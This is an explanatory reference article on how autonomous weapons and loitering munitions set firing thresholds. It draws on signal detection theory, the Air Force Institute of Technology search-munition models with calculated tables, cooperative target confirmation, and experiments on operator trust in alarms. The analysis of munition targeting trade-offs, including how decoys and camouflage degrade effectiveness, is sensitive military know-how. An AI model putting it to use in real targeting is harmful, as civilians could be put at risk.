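# Caution and usefulness in autonomous weapons: when holding fire costs operator trust

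## The two errors of an autonomous weapon, and what trust means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same definition, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). No definition has international agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Israeli Harpy as an early example, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s. A recent example is the Russian V2U of 2025, which can reportedly choose and strike a target with no radio link to an operator.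 The article also describes Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly wait for an operator to approve each strike. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends partly on what its owners let it do.

The software in an autonomous weapon has to turn an uncertain identification into a decision to attack or hold fire. A loitering weapon, for example, is a munition that flies over a set area in search of something to attack. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes one called LOCAAS, which could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. Should a weapon like this attack a vehicle if its software puts the probability that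 the vehicle is an enemy tank at 90%?

If the weapon attacks and the vehicle is a bus, that is a wrong attack, meaning an attack on something that is not a valid target, such as a civilian, a friendly unit or a decoy. If it flies on and the vehicle was a tank, that is a missed target. The Pentagon's nearest term for a wrong attack is "unintended engagement". When its directive on autonomy in weapons first appeared in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the stated aim of minimising failures that could lead to unintended engagements, an aim that does not cover missed targets.

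### Setting the firing threshold

The firing threshold is the level of confidence that a system must reach before it attacks or recommends an attack. Tanks tend to get high confidence scores and trucks low ones, but the two ranges overlap, because a tank under a camouflage net can look less like a tank than a truck with a long pipe on its roof. Wherever the threshold falls within the overlap, some tanks score below it and some trucks score above it. Raising the threshold makes the weapon attack fewer trucks but miss more tanks, because it gives the system no new information about the vehicle.

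Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar in the Second World War, treats this trade-off as inevitable. CREATE (2022), a University of Southern California research centre that applied the theory to aviation security, calls the choice of an acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment".

A better sensor can reduce both errors at once, because it moves the two ranges of scores further apart. On a ROC curve, which plots the share of real targets recognised against the share of non-targets mistaken for targets, changing the threshold moves the system to another point on the same curve, while a better sensor produces a new curve. Poor conditions push the ranges back together, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and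 its rate drops to under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon figures in a 2026 article in Air Force Times. In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are under camouflage.

Where to put the threshold, given the sensor, depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a valid target, C_wrong the harm of a wrong attack and C_missed the harm of a missed target, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. An attack then carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and holding fire carries p × C_missed. Attacking is the better choice when

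(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_missed,

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and the weapon should attack the vehicle that is 90% likely to be a tank. If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 9/10, and attacking and holding fire carry the same expected harm, because a 10% chance of nine units of harm equals a 90% chance of one unit. If a wrong attack is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99/100, and the weapon should hold fire. It should hold fire even on vehicles that are 98% likely to be tanks. In every hundred such vehicles it would let 98 tanks go, because attacking the other two vehicles would do more harm.

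Any threshold also implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, whether or not the person who set it had one in mind. A threshold of 99.9% implies that a wrong attack is 999 times as bad as a missed target. Herzog (2016) argues in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in medicine are often unaware of the ratio behind their thresholds, or reluctant to reveal it. In medicine, a miss can also be worse than a false alarm. In a National Academies appendix on screening, a false positive takes away 0.05 years of life, while 0.5 years are at stake for a patient who has the disease, which puts the threshold at about 9%.

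So calling a weapon over-cautious requires stating how much weight each of the two errors gets. A weapon is over-cautious if the targets it misses lead to more harm than it prevents by making fewer wrong attacks. Two people who weigh those harms differently can disagree about whether the same record shows over-caution.

The formula oversimplifies the comparison. The harm of bombing a bus is fairly clear in advance, while the harm of missing a tank depends on what the tank does next (it may retreat, or overrun a position an hour later) and on whether another weapon hits it. The first harm falls mostly on civilians and the second mostly on the weapon's own side. The law of war also forbids attacks directed at civilians whatever the military gain, so no value of C_missed can justify one.

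The rule needs p to be a true probability, but the software supplies only a score. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that did well in perfect conditions but performed badly after a subtle change to them, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). It was right about 25% of the time while rating its own confidence at 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. The 25% is an overall success rate, so it isn't exactly the chance that any one vehicle is a tank. But if the vehicle scored at 90% had only a 25% chance of being a tank, even a commander who thought the two errors equally bad should want the weapon to hold fire.

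The rule also allows only two outputs, attack and hold fire. A system can have a third, which is to refer doubtful cases to a human operator. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a system that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended must end it or obtain further operator input. Referral requires a working radio link. Work notes that a link would have added to the cost of LOCAAS and given an enemy something new to attack.

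### When real targets are rare

An accurate recogniser can still be wrong most of the times it signals a target if the base rate is low, meaning that real targets are rare among the objects the system encounters.

A hypothetical recogniser has two thresholds. At the lower one, it recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 5% of trucks for tanks. At the higher one, it recognises 60% of tanks and mistakes 0.5% of trucks for tanks. It scans 2,000 vehicles in a tank battle, where 1,000 are tanks, and another 2,000 on a busy road, where 20 are.

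| Vehicles met | Threshold | Tanks attacked | Tanks missed | Trucks attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tanks, 1,000 trucks | lower | 950 | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 1,000 tanks, 1,000 trucks | higher | 600 | 400 | 5 | 1% |
| 20 tanks, 1,980 trucks | lower | 19 | 1 | 99 | 84% |
| 20 tanks, 1,980 trucks | higher | 12 | 8 | 10 | 45% |

At the lower threshold, the recogniser classifies 95% of vehicles correctly in both places, but on the road 99 of its 118 attacks hit trucks. Raising the threshold greatly reduces these mistaken attacks, but nearly half the attacks on the road still hit trucks, and the weapon fails to attack eight of the 20 tanks.

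Whether the higher setting is over-cautious depends on the place too. Count the two errors as equally bad and add them up. In the tank battle the higher threshold takes the total from 100 errors to 405, and on the road it takes it from 100 to 18. (At nine to one the higher threshold comes out slightly ahead even in the tank battle, with 445 units of harm against 500.)

The base rate also changes what a score of 90% means. Suppose the software learned from pictures of which half showed tanks and half showed trucks. Among the pictured vehicles that scored 90%, there were nine tanks for every truck. On the road, where trucks outnumber tanks by 99 to one, there will be nine tanks for every 99 trucks with that score, so the chance that the weapon has found a tank is one in twelve.

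The same arithmetic applies to warning systems. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that because collisions are rare, only a small share of even a good detector's alarms will precede an actual collision. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) make the same point about very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, and add that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all. A single accuracy figure does not reveal this problem. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers at major machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluated their classifiers at one fixed threshold or only on the top-ranked cases. They recommended testing across thresholds and base rates instead.

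A weapon's base rate depends on where its owners send it. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. Work rates its risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS had to search open country. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it, because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially in wider or longer searches.

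### Trust, and what operators do

The cost rule counts each missed target once. It has no term for how a run of missed targets affects the people who use the weapon. That effect could be larger than the loss from the misses themselves, because if they switch the weapon off, they also lose every target it would have hit.

Whether operators will use the weapon is usually treated as a question of trust, a word that covers several things. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See (2004), defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". This attitude is distinct from the operator's behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator can therefore trust a system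 but leave it off because there is no time to start it, or because starting it takes more work than it saves.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the system signals a target, from reliance, which is not acting or checking when the system is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any use of automation.) A gunner with a target recogniser complies by turning the gun towards an alert, and relies on the recogniser by not scanning the treeline while it is quiet. With a weapon that fires by itself, compliance means letting the attack go ahead, and reliance means treating the ground it has searched as clear. Wrong attacks seem to be a reason to stop complying and missed targets a reason to stop relying, but how far people keep the two separate is a question for experiments.

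Disuse is ignoring, overriding or switching off a system that would have helped. The term comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who contrast it with misuse, or overreliance. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Their examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Automation bias, accepting a machine's output without enough checking, is a form of misuse. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of research on autonomous weapons, also uses "automation bias" for under-trust, which is the opposite failure.

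Low trust is sometimes correct. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level leads to misuse, and trust below it leads to disuse. An operator who expects little of a weapon that flies past most tanks has calibrated trust. Switching the weapon off is disuse only if, despite the tanks it misses, it would have done more good than what the operator does instead.

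### From a high threshold to a weapon left switched off

Caution can defeat itself if a high firing threshold produces many missed targets, operators notice them and lose trust, and the weapon falls into disuse as a result. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, comes close to this claim, warning that too little leeway for a capable system "quickly translates into under-reliance". Leeway there means freedom to make decisions in general, and the firing threshold is one part of it. Krause also expects catastrophic errors in combat to erode trust, and describes the evidence on trust within the armed forces as thin.

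According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause of disuse is false alarms from a threshold set too low, often because nobody considered the base rate when weighing false alarms against omissions. Raising the threshold may win back operators who stopped using the system because of false alarms, but it may also lead operators to abandon the system because it misses targets. It is not obvious in advance which loss is bigger.

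Each link can also fail. A high threshold makes the weapon miss few additional targets if its sensor is good enough or the targets are in the open. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works well in massive offensives because nobody has camouflaged the tanks.

Operators may not notice when a weapon fails to attack a real target. If a loitering weapon without a radio link passes over a hidden tank, it leaves no trace of the error, and its operator may conclude that the area was empty. A wrong attack is easier to notice because it leaves wreckage and often witnesses. Even people who do see a system's record don't always use it well. In Meyer's earlier *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants found it hard to ignore a warning that carried no valid information.

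Operators may also keep trusting a weapon after misses they notice, if they understand the reason for them. Research on trust between people, which Lee and See extend to machines, suggests that trust is less fragile when it rests on an understanding of the other party's motives than on reliable performance alone. A crew may accept that their weapon fails to fire at some tanks if they know it holds fire to spare buses. Without knowing about the threshold, they would think the weapon does not work.

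Low trust may not lead to disuse, because soldiers may have orders to use a weapon they distrust, or may have nothing better available. Disuse also has causes unrelated to missed targets. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), these include operators not realising that they can choose between automated and manual control, and operators misjudging how useful each would be. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help with the flight, and so before seeing it miss anything.

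## A search munition that must find one target among many decoys

The number of targets a weapon misses because of a higher threshold depends on its sensor and on what else is in the search area. In the 2000s, researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, calculated this for expendable munitions like LOCAAS, which dive on the first thing they recognise as a target. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, looked for the threshold that gives such a munition the best chance of attacking its target while keeping the chance of a wrong attack under a limit set by the munition's designer or the mission planner. They write that keeping wrong attacks rare is "crucial for making autonomous operation acceptable to the war fighter".

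An expendable munition can attack only once. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, uses this to distinguish the problem from classic search theory, where finding something does not use up the searcher. A munition that mistakenly dives on a truck will never reach the tank further along its path. A threshold that prevents wrong attacks may therefore, up to a point, increase the number of targets attacked.

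Jacques reports that in earlier analyses the rate of wrong attacks affected success more than any other factor. In his example, a munition searches 50 square kilometres for a single target. Its chance of success drops quickly once the area has enough lookalikes to trigger more than one wrong attack per 100 square kilometres. The rate depends on the place as well as the software. A munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will meet far fewer lookalikes than one looking for a command van near a highway junction.

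### How the model works

The simplest scenario in Kish and colleagues' work has one stationary target, equally likely to be anywhere in a rectangular area, and randomly scattered false targets. A false target is anything the software might mistake for the real one, such as a decoy, a civilian truck or clutter. The munition sweeps the area once and encounters everything in it, unless it attacks something first.

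Let P be the chance that the munition recognises the target when it meets it. Lowering the firing threshold raises P, but it also raises f, the share of false targets that the munition mistakes for the real one. Kish and colleagues link the two with a ROC curve that they adapted from medical statistics:

f = P / ((1 − c)P + c)

The constant c measures how well the sensor and its software distinguish real targets from false ones. A real target's odds of passing the threshold are always c times those of a false target. At c = 1, f equals P, and the munition does no better than chance. At c = 100, a munition that recognises half of all real targets mistakes about 1% of false targets for real ones. According to Rosario's *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (2007), a thesis from the same institute, flying lower or slower raises c because the sensor gets more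 pixels, or more time, on each object.

Let N be the number of false targets that the planner expects in the area. If the munition could fly the whole sweep without attacking, an average of fN false targets would fool it. Because they lie at random, following a Poisson distribution, the chance that none of them fools it is e^(−fN). The target may come early or late in the sweep. Averaging over its possible positions gives (1 − e^(−fN)) / (fN), the chance that no false target has used up the munition before it gets there. It then still has to recognise the target, so

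chance of attacking the target = P × (1 − e^(−fN)) / (fN).

The munition attacks nothing at all only if it fails to recognise the target and no false target fools it, which has a probability of (1 − P) × e^(−fN). The remaining possibility is a wrong attack:

chance of a wrong attack = 1 − chance of attacking the target − (1 − P) × e^(−fN).

### What a cap on wrong attacks costs

Kish and colleagues work through an example with c = 100 and 25 expected false targets. With no cap, the best setting is P = 0.723. The munition then mistakes 2.5% of false targets for real ones, or an average of 0.64 of the 25. It has a 74% chance of reaching the target without first attacking a false one. It attacks the target in 53.5% of sorties, a false target in 31.8%, and nothing in 14.7%.

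Even this setting is quite cautious. At P = 1, the munition would attack the first object it met, which the formulas give only a 4% chance of being the target. At P = 0.9, they give a 38% chance of attacking the target and a 61% chance of a wrong attack. Raising the threshold from there to P = 0.723 makes the munition attack the target more often and false targets about half as often.

Beyond that point, reducing wrong attacks also reduces attacks on the target. The first two rows of the table come from Kish and colleagues. The other three rows and all results introduced with "the formulas give" are this reference's own calculations.

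| Cap on wrong attacks | P | Target attacked | False target attacked | No attack | Target attacks lost per wrong attack avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.723 | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% | |
| 20% | 0.563 | 48.3% | 20% | 31.7% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.339 | 31.9% | 10% | 58.1% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 0.185 | 18.0% | 5% | 77.0% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 0.039 | 3.9% | 1% | 95.1% | 3.5 |

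As the cap tightens, the munition gives up more attacks on the target for each wrong attack it avoids. In a hundred sorties, a 20% cap avoids about twelve wrong attacks and gives up five attacks on the target. Tightening the cap from 5% to 1% avoids four wrong attacks and gives up fourteen attacks on the target. At 1%, the munition attacks its target about as rarely as if it dived on the first object it saw.

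Very strict caps also do little to improve the quality of the remaining attacks. With no cap, 63% of attacks hit the target. A cap of 1% raises the share to 80%, and it cannot go higher, because at strict thresholds the munition attacks the target about c/N times as often as a false target, and here c/N is 4. A crew that looked only at what their munitions had hit would see this moderate improvement but miss the rise in sorties that ended without an attack, from 15% to 95%. ROC curves do not directly show the share of attacks that hit the target. Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, notes that they give the chance of a declaration for a given kind of object, when it is more useful to know how likely a declared target is to be real.

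The ratio of 4 also limits who should use this munition. At every threshold, it makes at least one wrong attack for every four attacks on the target. Someone who thinks a wrong attack is five times as bad as a missed target should therefore leave it on the aircraft, since it would always do more harm than good. If they think a wrong attack is only twice as bad, the munition is worth using, but a 5% cap is too cautious. Compared with a 10% cap, it loses 2.8 attacks on the target for each wrong attack it prevents.

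The ceiling of 80% comes from the ROC curve that Kish and colleagues chose. If the scores of targets and false targets followed two bell curves of equal width, a common alternative, a strict enough threshold could make almost every attack correct, though attacks would be very rare. Kish and colleagues expect their general trends to hold for any ROC curve. For any curve of the usual bowed shape, as the threshold gets stricter, the munition misses more real targets for each false attack it avoids.

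A better sensor raises the chance of attacking the target more than a looser cap does. If c rises to 1,000 and the cap stays at 5%, the formulas give a 74% chance, compared with 18% before. With the original sensor, the chance is only 53.5% even without a cap. With the better sensor and a 1% cap, the munition still attacks the target in 32% of sorties.

Rosario suggests that commanders could use the ratio of c to the number of false targets as a rule of thumb, and gives a minimum of 4 as an illustration. The example from Kish and colleagues has exactly that ratio. A commander who wanted wrong attacks in at most 5% of sorties would need a much higher ratio, unless they were willing to have 77 of every 100 munitions go unused.

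### Where and when to be cautious

Caution prevents fewer successful attacks when there are more targets, because a munition that passes over a doubtful target can still attack another. In a second scenario, Kish and colleagues put an average of five targets among 50 false ones. With no cap on false-target attacks, the munition attacks a real target in 79.3% of sorties and a false one in 16.1%. A 10% cap lowers the rate of real-target attacks to 71.1%, whereas in the single-target example the same cap lowers it from 53.5% to 32%.

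Caution reduces attacks on the real target most in the third scenario, where the planner knows roughly where the target is. The target's position follows a bell curve around a central point, and the munition spirals outwards from that point to a distance of ten standard deviations. With no cap, it attacks the target in 61.5% of sorties and a false target in the other 38.5%. With a 20% cap and a constant threshold, it attacks the target in only 5.7%.

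Most of that loss comes from the size of the search area. The target is almost certainly near the centre, but hundreds of false targets lie further out, and a munition that misses the target will then encounter them. To keep wrong attacks under 20% across the whole area, the threshold must be so high that the munition also ignores the target. If the planner stops the search at two standard deviations, the formulas give about 55% under the same cap, compared with 5.7% for the whole area. A smaller search area therefore avoids most of the loss without allowing more wrong attacks, though someone who saw only the 5.7% might blame the cap.

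Kish and colleagues found a similar solution by letting the threshold vary during the flight. In the third scenario, the best schedule in effect switches the sensor off once the munition is far enough from the centre, and this does much better than a constant threshold. In the other two scenarios, where false targets are equally common everywhere, the best schedule beats the best constant threshold by at most 3.4% with a single target and 3.6% with several. The researchers say this gain may not justify the added complexity.

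Without a cap, the schedule in those two scenarios ends with what they call a "go for broke" tactic. Early in the flight, a wrong attack would probably forfeit the munition's chance at a target still ahead. Later, a wrong attack loses less because less ground remains to be searched, and a munition that lands unused is worth nothing in the model. The best threshold therefore falls throughout the flight. Before the end, P reaches 1, and the munition attacks the next object it meets, whatever it is.

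This tactic makes sense only if a wrong attack wastes the munition and does no other harm. Rosario points out that a false target could be a hospital, and hitting it would be just as harmful at the end of the flight as at the start. As Kish and colleagues lower the cap, the best schedule flattens towards a constant threshold, so a tight cap removes most of the effect. A crew would also find it harder to predict a munition that becomes less selective as it runs out of time, and would gain very little from it.

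### A second look from another munition

Launching more munitions is one way to make up for a strict threshold. If four munitions each had a 5% cap on the chance of a wrong attack and their errors were independent, the formulas give a 55% chance that at least one attacks the target and a 19% chance of at least one wrong attack. A single munition with no cap is about as likely to attack the target, but makes a wrong attack in 32% of sorties. Jacques warns against adding up munitions in this way, because they all search the same ground and meet the same false targets, so their errors would not be independent.

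The munitions can also check each other's targets, which the researchers call cooperative classification. When one munition declares a target, a second must classify the same object as a target before either attacks. At c = 100 and P = 0.8, a single munition mistakes 3.8% of false targets for real ones. If two munitions must match and their errors are independent, the pair recognises 64% of real targets and mistakes only 0.15% of false ones. A single munition with its threshold raised until it recognised 64% of real targets would still mistake 1.7% of false ones. The second look does better than a higher threshold because it adds information about the object.

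Jacques simulated two munitions following the same path, with and without the confirmation rule. When false targets were common and the warhead destroyed its target half the time, confirmation raised the chance of success from 14.3% to 37.5%. It lowered the chance from 72.3% to 70.3% when false targets were rare and the warhead was more powerful. There were few wrong attacks to prevent in that case, so the rule mainly caused the pair to reject more real targets.

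In *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Dunkel (2002) found the same pattern in a simulation of eight munitions. Each attack on a target had a 50% chance of destroying it. The left column of the table shows how many wrong attacks a munition operating alone would make per square kilometre searched. The other columns show averages for the whole group.

| Wrong attacks per km² searched | Targets destroyed, no cooperation | Wrong attacks, no cooperation | Targets destroyed, with confirmation | Wrong attacks, with confirmation |
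|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 0 | 1.89 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 2.35 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 | 3.72 | 1.78 | 0.41 |

On the ground with the most false targets, confirmation reduced wrong attacks by almost 90%. The group also destroyed more real targets, because it had more munitions left. On ground with no false targets, it destroyed slightly fewer, because second looks took time away from searching.

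Dunkel also tried cooperation without confirmation, where any munition could attack a target that another had reported. This performed worse than no cooperation, because several munitions would attack the same object, and if the first report was wrong, all of them were wasted on a false target. Dunkel used an optimisation procedure to choose the settings for this kind of cooperation, with equal weight on destroying targets and avoiding wrong attacks. On the ground with the most false targets, the procedure chose settings under which none of the eight munitions attacked anything and all of them flew until they ran out of fuel.

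How much a second look helps depends on whether the two munitions make the same mistakes. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of false target, which a munition mistakes for real ones 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. Weighted by how common each kind is, the average is 10%. But an object that one munition has already misidentified is probably one of the more deceptive ones, so the chance that a second munition also misidentifies it is 14.5%. Both munitions would then misidentify 1.45% of false targets, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Jacques recommends that they approach from different directions, so that they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

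Confirmation also requires the munitions to communicate. Dunkel assumed that every message reached every munition and left limited communication range for later research. Communication links would bring back the extra cost and vulnerability that Work mentions for LOCAAS.

### How far the assumptions hold

Rosario describes two tests of the model, both from other theses at the institute. In one, a detailed Air Force simulation reproduced the predicted rates of attack on the target. In the other, a remote-controlled car with a camera searched for coloured shapes of different sizes, and the formula for the ROC curve fitted its mistakes. These are good checks on the mathematics, but the simulation used the same scenario as the theory, and the coloured shapes were not hidden, as real targets may be.

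The model requires an estimate of the number of false targets. Kish and colleagues say planners can get this from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, meaning its list of units and equipment. That list might include decoys, but it won't include buses or farm machinery. When the number is uncertain, Rosario advises planners to overestimate it, because the real chance of a wrong attack will then stay below the cap. He expects the resulting threshold to be close to the best one. But the formulas show that overestimating can make the munition more cautious than planners intended. Under a 5% cap, a planner who expects 50 false targets when there are 25 reduces the chance of attacking the target from 18% to about 10%. The chance of a wrong attack also falls, to 2.5%, which is half of what the planner was willing to accept.

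Dunkel also left out moving targets for simplicity, but conceded that most enemies "do not stand still and wait for us to shoot them". A moving target could leave the area before the munition arrived, or cross into a strip that the munition had already searched. For a group of munitions, movement also makes it harder to tell whether two sightings are of the same vehicle.

Every result above also depends on c, and measurements from the same period suggest that 100 was optimistic. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, reported on a study by the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that included independent tests of software that recognises vehicles in radar images. The software labelled 50% of other vehicles as targets when it detected 90% of targets, and 10% when it detected 50%. Both results fit the formula from Kish and colleagues with c = 9.

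With c = 9 and 25 false targets, the formulas give at best a 19% chance of attacking the target and a 71% chance of a wrong attack. If the chance of a wrong attack is capped at 5%, the munition would attack its target in fewer than 2% of sorties. When the testers counted only vehicles about the size of a target, the software accepted 90% of both the right and the wrong ones, which corresponds to c = 1, or guessing. Even when the software missed half the targets, clutter on empty ground set off 0.02 false alarms per square kilometre, twice the rate at which Jacques found that success begins to drop quickly. The board concluded that automatic target recognition was "not yet ready for fully autonomous weapon release".

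Those tests are more than twenty years old, and a current recogniser may have a much higher c, but c will still vary with conditions. Dougherty's report shows the ROC curve getting worse in complex scenes, and worse again when the enemy uses camouflage and deception. The fall in Maven's accuracy in bad weather suggests that this is still a problem. A threshold set for a clear day will not give the same rate of wrong attacks in fog.

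An enemy can also deliberately worsen both of the model's main quantities, using camouflage to lower c and decoys to raise N. If the enemy in the example puts out another 25 decoys and the planner keeps to the 5% cap, the formulas give a 9.5% chance of attacking the target, about half of what it was. The decoys can have this effect even if they rarely fool the munition, because the planner has to raise the threshold as soon as they are known to be there. In the model, the number of false targets is a property of the area, like its size, and does not depend on how an enemy responds to the munition. Vehicles with several warheads would suffer less, because one wrong attack would not end their search. Kish's dissertation on the same problem, *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (2005), examines how performance changes with the number of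 warheads.

Finally, Kish and colleagues assume that the munition's acceptability to its users depends on keeping wrong attacks rare. Rosario writes that autonomous munitions will need a high level of trust, and proposes that commanders decide whether to use them by comparing the chance of attacking the target with the chance of a wrong attack. Neither considers how commanders would react to sorties in which the munition attacks nothing. Under the 5% cap, a unit that launched a hundred munitions would on average see 18 attack their targets and five attack something else. The other 77 would fly until they ran out of fuel, and the unit would lose them too. The researchers could calculate these results from the threshold, but they did not ask any war fighters whether they would keep launching a munition with this record.

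## Experiments on how operators react to missed targets and false alarms

Kish and colleagues assumed that operators care mainly about wrong attacks. Psychologists have tested how people react to false alarms, which correspond to wrong attacks, and to misses. Most of these experiments used students and aids that raise an alert but leave the action to a person. Misses change how people behave, mainly by making them look for targets themselves, but false alarms have usually done more damage.

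### Two aids that are wrong equally often

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two jobs at once. They had to use a joystick to stop a ball from drifting to the edge of a box. They also had to watch a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and press a key whenever its value left the safe range. The value left that range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

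One group of students worked without an aid, and the others had one that spoke an alert when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, and another signalled all 40 failures but also raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. A third never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The last two were each right 60% of the time, and the researchers told the students in advance which error to expect. In the table, sensitivity measures how well the students themselves told failures from normal readings (zero is guessing, and higher is better).

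| Aid | Failures signalled | False alarms | Students' sensitivity | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students with the miss-prone aid complied with every correct alert, and took only 0.37 seconds to do so. But they did not rely on its silence; they kept reading the gauge and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. Because of this extra attention, they tracked less accurately on the joystick task. In the seconds before any failure or alert, their average tracking error was 182, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect aid or none.

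False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students agreed with 93% of the correct alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid but took 1.69 seconds to do so, which suggests that they checked the gauge first. This aid was always right when it was silent, so they could have ignored the gauge until it gave an alert. But their tracking error while it was silent was 243, the worst of the four groups, though the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant.

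The agreement rates in the study imply that students gave the wrong answer in about 15 of the 80 trials with the false-alarm-prone aid and about nine with the miss-prone one. The two groups differed by roughly 1.6 standard deviations in sensitivity and 1.4 in response time. These differences are very large, but their true size is uncertain because the groups had only eight and seven students, after the researchers dropped one whose tracking was unusually poor.

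Dixon and colleagues measured what the students did but did not ask how much they trusted the aid. The students were also right to check the gauge when the miss-prone aid was silent, because it missed a failure in 32 of the 72 cases when it was silent. They relied on it less because it was unreliable. They detected failures no better than students who had no aid, so they would have lost little by switching it off.

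The 0.37 seconds also matter for weapons. Students working without an aid needed 0.91 seconds on the matching trials, so those with the miss-prone aid probably acted on its alerts without reading the gauge again. A strict firing threshold could have the same effect on an operator who supervises a weapon and can veto its attacks. If nearly all its past attacks were correct, the operator has little reason to check the next one. Caution would then make operators rely less on the weapon when it holds fire, but also make them less likely to stop the few wrong attacks that remain.

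### When nobody points out the misses

Earlier experiments with simulated drone flights had suggested the same asymmetry. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while a monitor with either a low or a high threshold checked the drone's systems. Frequent false alarms led people to look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks. If compliance and reliance were independent, only misses should have had that effect.

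Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons why false alarms also reduce reliance. The interruptions may have been distracting, since the aid prone to false alarms spoke in 72 trials and the miss-prone one in eight. Students may also have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next doubtful alert, though their slow responses count against this. A third possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator who looks at the gauge after a false alarm sees the mistake at once, but may learn of a miss much later or never. People who keep noticing errors may decide the aid is generally unreliable and stop distinguishing between its alerts and its silences.

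In this experiment the misses were unusually easy to notice. The students expected them, and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether their own answer had been correct. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, gave no such feedback on an aid's misses. They also changed only the aid's threshold, keeping its ability to tell signals from noise the same.

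The 60 students operated a drill in a simulated mine, earning three minerals a second for keeping the mouse inside a moving box. A cart in a hidden second window sometimes turned red. Students earned 100 minerals for responding while it was red and lost 50 for responding at the wrong time. An aid played a tone when it detected a red cart. At the lowest of its four thresholds, it detected 91% of red carts and raised false alarms for 15% of the others. At the highest, it detected 67% and raised false alarms for 3%.

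As the threshold rose, the share of carts that the aid missed increased from 9% to 33%. If the students had noticed and stopped relying on its silence, they would have opened the second window more often without a tone, but the number of these unprompted checks did not differ significantly between the groups. The higher rate of false alarms did not make students ignore the aid either, as they responded to about 97% of tones overall. The threshold accounted for about half of the variation in how often they opened the window after a tone, but only because a lower threshold produced more tones.

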